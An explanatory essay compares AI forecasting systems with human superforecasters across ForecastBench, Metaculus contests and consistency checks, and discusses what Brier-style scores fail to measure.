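Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared error of a single forecast. If the bank cuts rates, she scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating her confidence would worsen her expected score, as it does when models are trained to state their confidence.

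Scores on different questions are hard to compare, since some questions are much easier than others. ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, therefore subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For questions taken from prediction markets, that measure is the market's Brier score. If the market gave the rate cut 70%, it scored 0.09, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means she did better than the market.

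### ForecastBench

ForecastBench releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from databases (for example, whether an interest rate will be higher in a month). The rest are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms (for example, whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of bird flu before 2026).

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that the median public forecast ranked second in 2024, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by autumn 2025 as AI systems overtook it. The best model at that point, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with an adjusted score of 0.101 across both kinds of question against their 0.081 (lower is better).

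In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. This result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

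The human forecasts in ForecastBench date from July 2024, and no superforecaster has answered the questions that the newer systems answered. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench compares AI systems with forecasts that skilled individuals made at one time, which may be much less accurate than the best that people can produce.

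### How much comes from the market?

On market questions, the systems in ForecastBench's main ranking start from human forecasts, because their prompts include the market price from ten days before the deadline. The superforecasters had this price too. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 largely copied the price, and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works out what copying is worth. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. These were the results for market questions in August 2026:

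| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models did hardly better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. When they were given it, they did worse than if they had just repeated it. But Cassi's system beat even the later price, so copying can't explain its whole score. Both it and the superforecasters added information beyond the market price.

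The evidence for this is thinner than it looks in the table, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have answers so far. Dominus also tested 527 entries. After a correction for testing so many, none had demonstrably beaten the market, and 442 had done worse. However, other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before this analysis, so they aren't just the luckiest two of the 527.

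Good Judgment claims that its superforecasters have consistently forecast US Federal Reserve decisions better than the market, and that an AI system tested by the Financial Times only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the average Brier score only if such forecasts come true more than 96% of the time, and one meeting can't show whether they do.

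### The Metaculus contests

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal cup run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, for the first time. The cup is open to people and machines. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the winning system. In the spring cup, people had taken the first two places and an AI had come third.

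Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters a lot. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next. Over fifty questions, chance alone would move the average difference by about 0.02, which is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. The human entrants also may not be the world's best forecasters, and it is unclear how much the winning system relied on other people's forecasts.

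Metaculus runs a stricter contest called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") face the ten best bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect which bots were chosen. Each team's forecast was normally the median of its members' forecasts.

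For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the true outcome. If the Pros gave it 73% and the bots 60%, the bots score about −20. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these averages:

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for the Pros? |
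|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer score is what the bots would get if the Pros gave the true outcome 73% and the bots gave it 72.8%. A gap this small is almost certain to arise by chance even between equal teams, but it doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, the margin of error ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

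Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depends as much on which AIs compete as on which people do.

The two contests are separate results, but both suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters over a few months.

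### Do the forecasts fit together?

A forecaster can have a good average score and still give probabilities that contradict each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested language models for such contradictions. They asked the models logically related questions and calculated how much a trader could gain by betting against the answers, much as traders do in logical induction. These checks can be run before the outcomes are known, and models that did better on them also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

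Consistency and accuracy should be somewhat correlated, because forecasts that are all close to the truth can't contradict each other much. But removing contradictions does little by itself to improve accuracy. Changing forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain to 0.5 each lowers the error only from 0.52 to 0.50. Someone who had looked at the clouds and said 0.9 and 0.1 would have an error of 0.02 if it rained. Consistency checks can therefore give early warning of inaccurate forecasts, but they can't replace a record of accurate ones.

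People contradict themselves too. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test that asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance within three months and 41% within six, leaving only one percentage point for the second three months. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%. If the risk stayed constant, 15% over three months would imply about 28% over six, so their answers were fairly consistent. The test is older than today's language models, so it can't show which group they resemble.

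AI systems have had particular trouble with conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash *if* the Democrats win. A coherent forecaster's probability for a Democratic win, multiplied by the probability of a crash given that win, equals the probability of both. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted in November 2026 thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but better measurements were months away.

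There is also some evidence on whether AI systems act on their own probabilities. Stair AI (2026), which sells software for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents, but no people, bet on football's World Cup. In 24% of bets, an agent bet against the outcome that its own reasoning most supported. This can be rational. If an agent thinks Brazil has a 60% chance of winning and the market price implies 75%, betting against Brazil is a good bet. It is more telling that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities.

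### What the scores leave out

Forecasting requires someone to choose the questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) reports that AI systems in the company's trials wrote questions that were ambiguous or assumed data that didn't exist. In October, a founder of the AI forecasting company Mantic said in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, and neither supports its claim with a score.

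Misjudging the chance of a rare disaster barely affects a forecaster's average score. Suppose the true chance of a war in the next three months is 2%. A forecaster who says 0% has an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 2%, although a government would care a great deal about the difference. This affects real benchmarks, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

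Forecasting contests also reward answers to questions that somebody has already thought of. In 1900, after decades of failed searches, an astronomer might have given a 2% chance that anyone would confirm the existence of the planet Vulcan by 1910. She would have earned an almost perfect score of 0.0004 whether she thought the sun's glare was hiding the planet or suspected that Newton's theory was wrong. No contest in 1900 could have asked whether gravity was a curvature of space and time, because nobody had proposed the idea.

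### Prediction without understanding

A Popperian would say the main problem with comparing AI systems and people on measured tasks is that winning every forecasting contest would show that an AI is a good instrument, but not that it is a good thinker. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could learn from it that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but not how to design one that wouldn't. They would still need their own theories, and could use the oracle only to test them.

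Current AI forecasters are less like the oracle than this suggests, because they write out reasons that people can criticise. But the contests score only the final probability, so a forecaster with bad reasons scores as well as one with good reasons if both give the same probability. The objection is right that no forecasting score measures the ability to invent explanations.

Another objection is that the AIs may be better informed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The writer, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks this capacity for research is AI's main advantage and that AI's judgement is generally worse than ours. If rationality means reacting well to the evidence one already has, as Christensen thinks, some of the AIs'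 success has little to do with rationality. A cleaner test would give people and AIs the same documents and enough time to read them.

Finding evidence is part of forming beliefs well. Someone who buys a house without reading the survey is less rational than someone who reads it, even if both reason perfectly from what they know. A reasoner whose probabilities are repeatedly closer to the truth, on questions nobody can yet answer, is more rational in at least this sense. By that standard, the best AI systems were more rational by autumn 2025 than the members of the public who took part in ForecastBench, whether or not the systems understood what they predicted.
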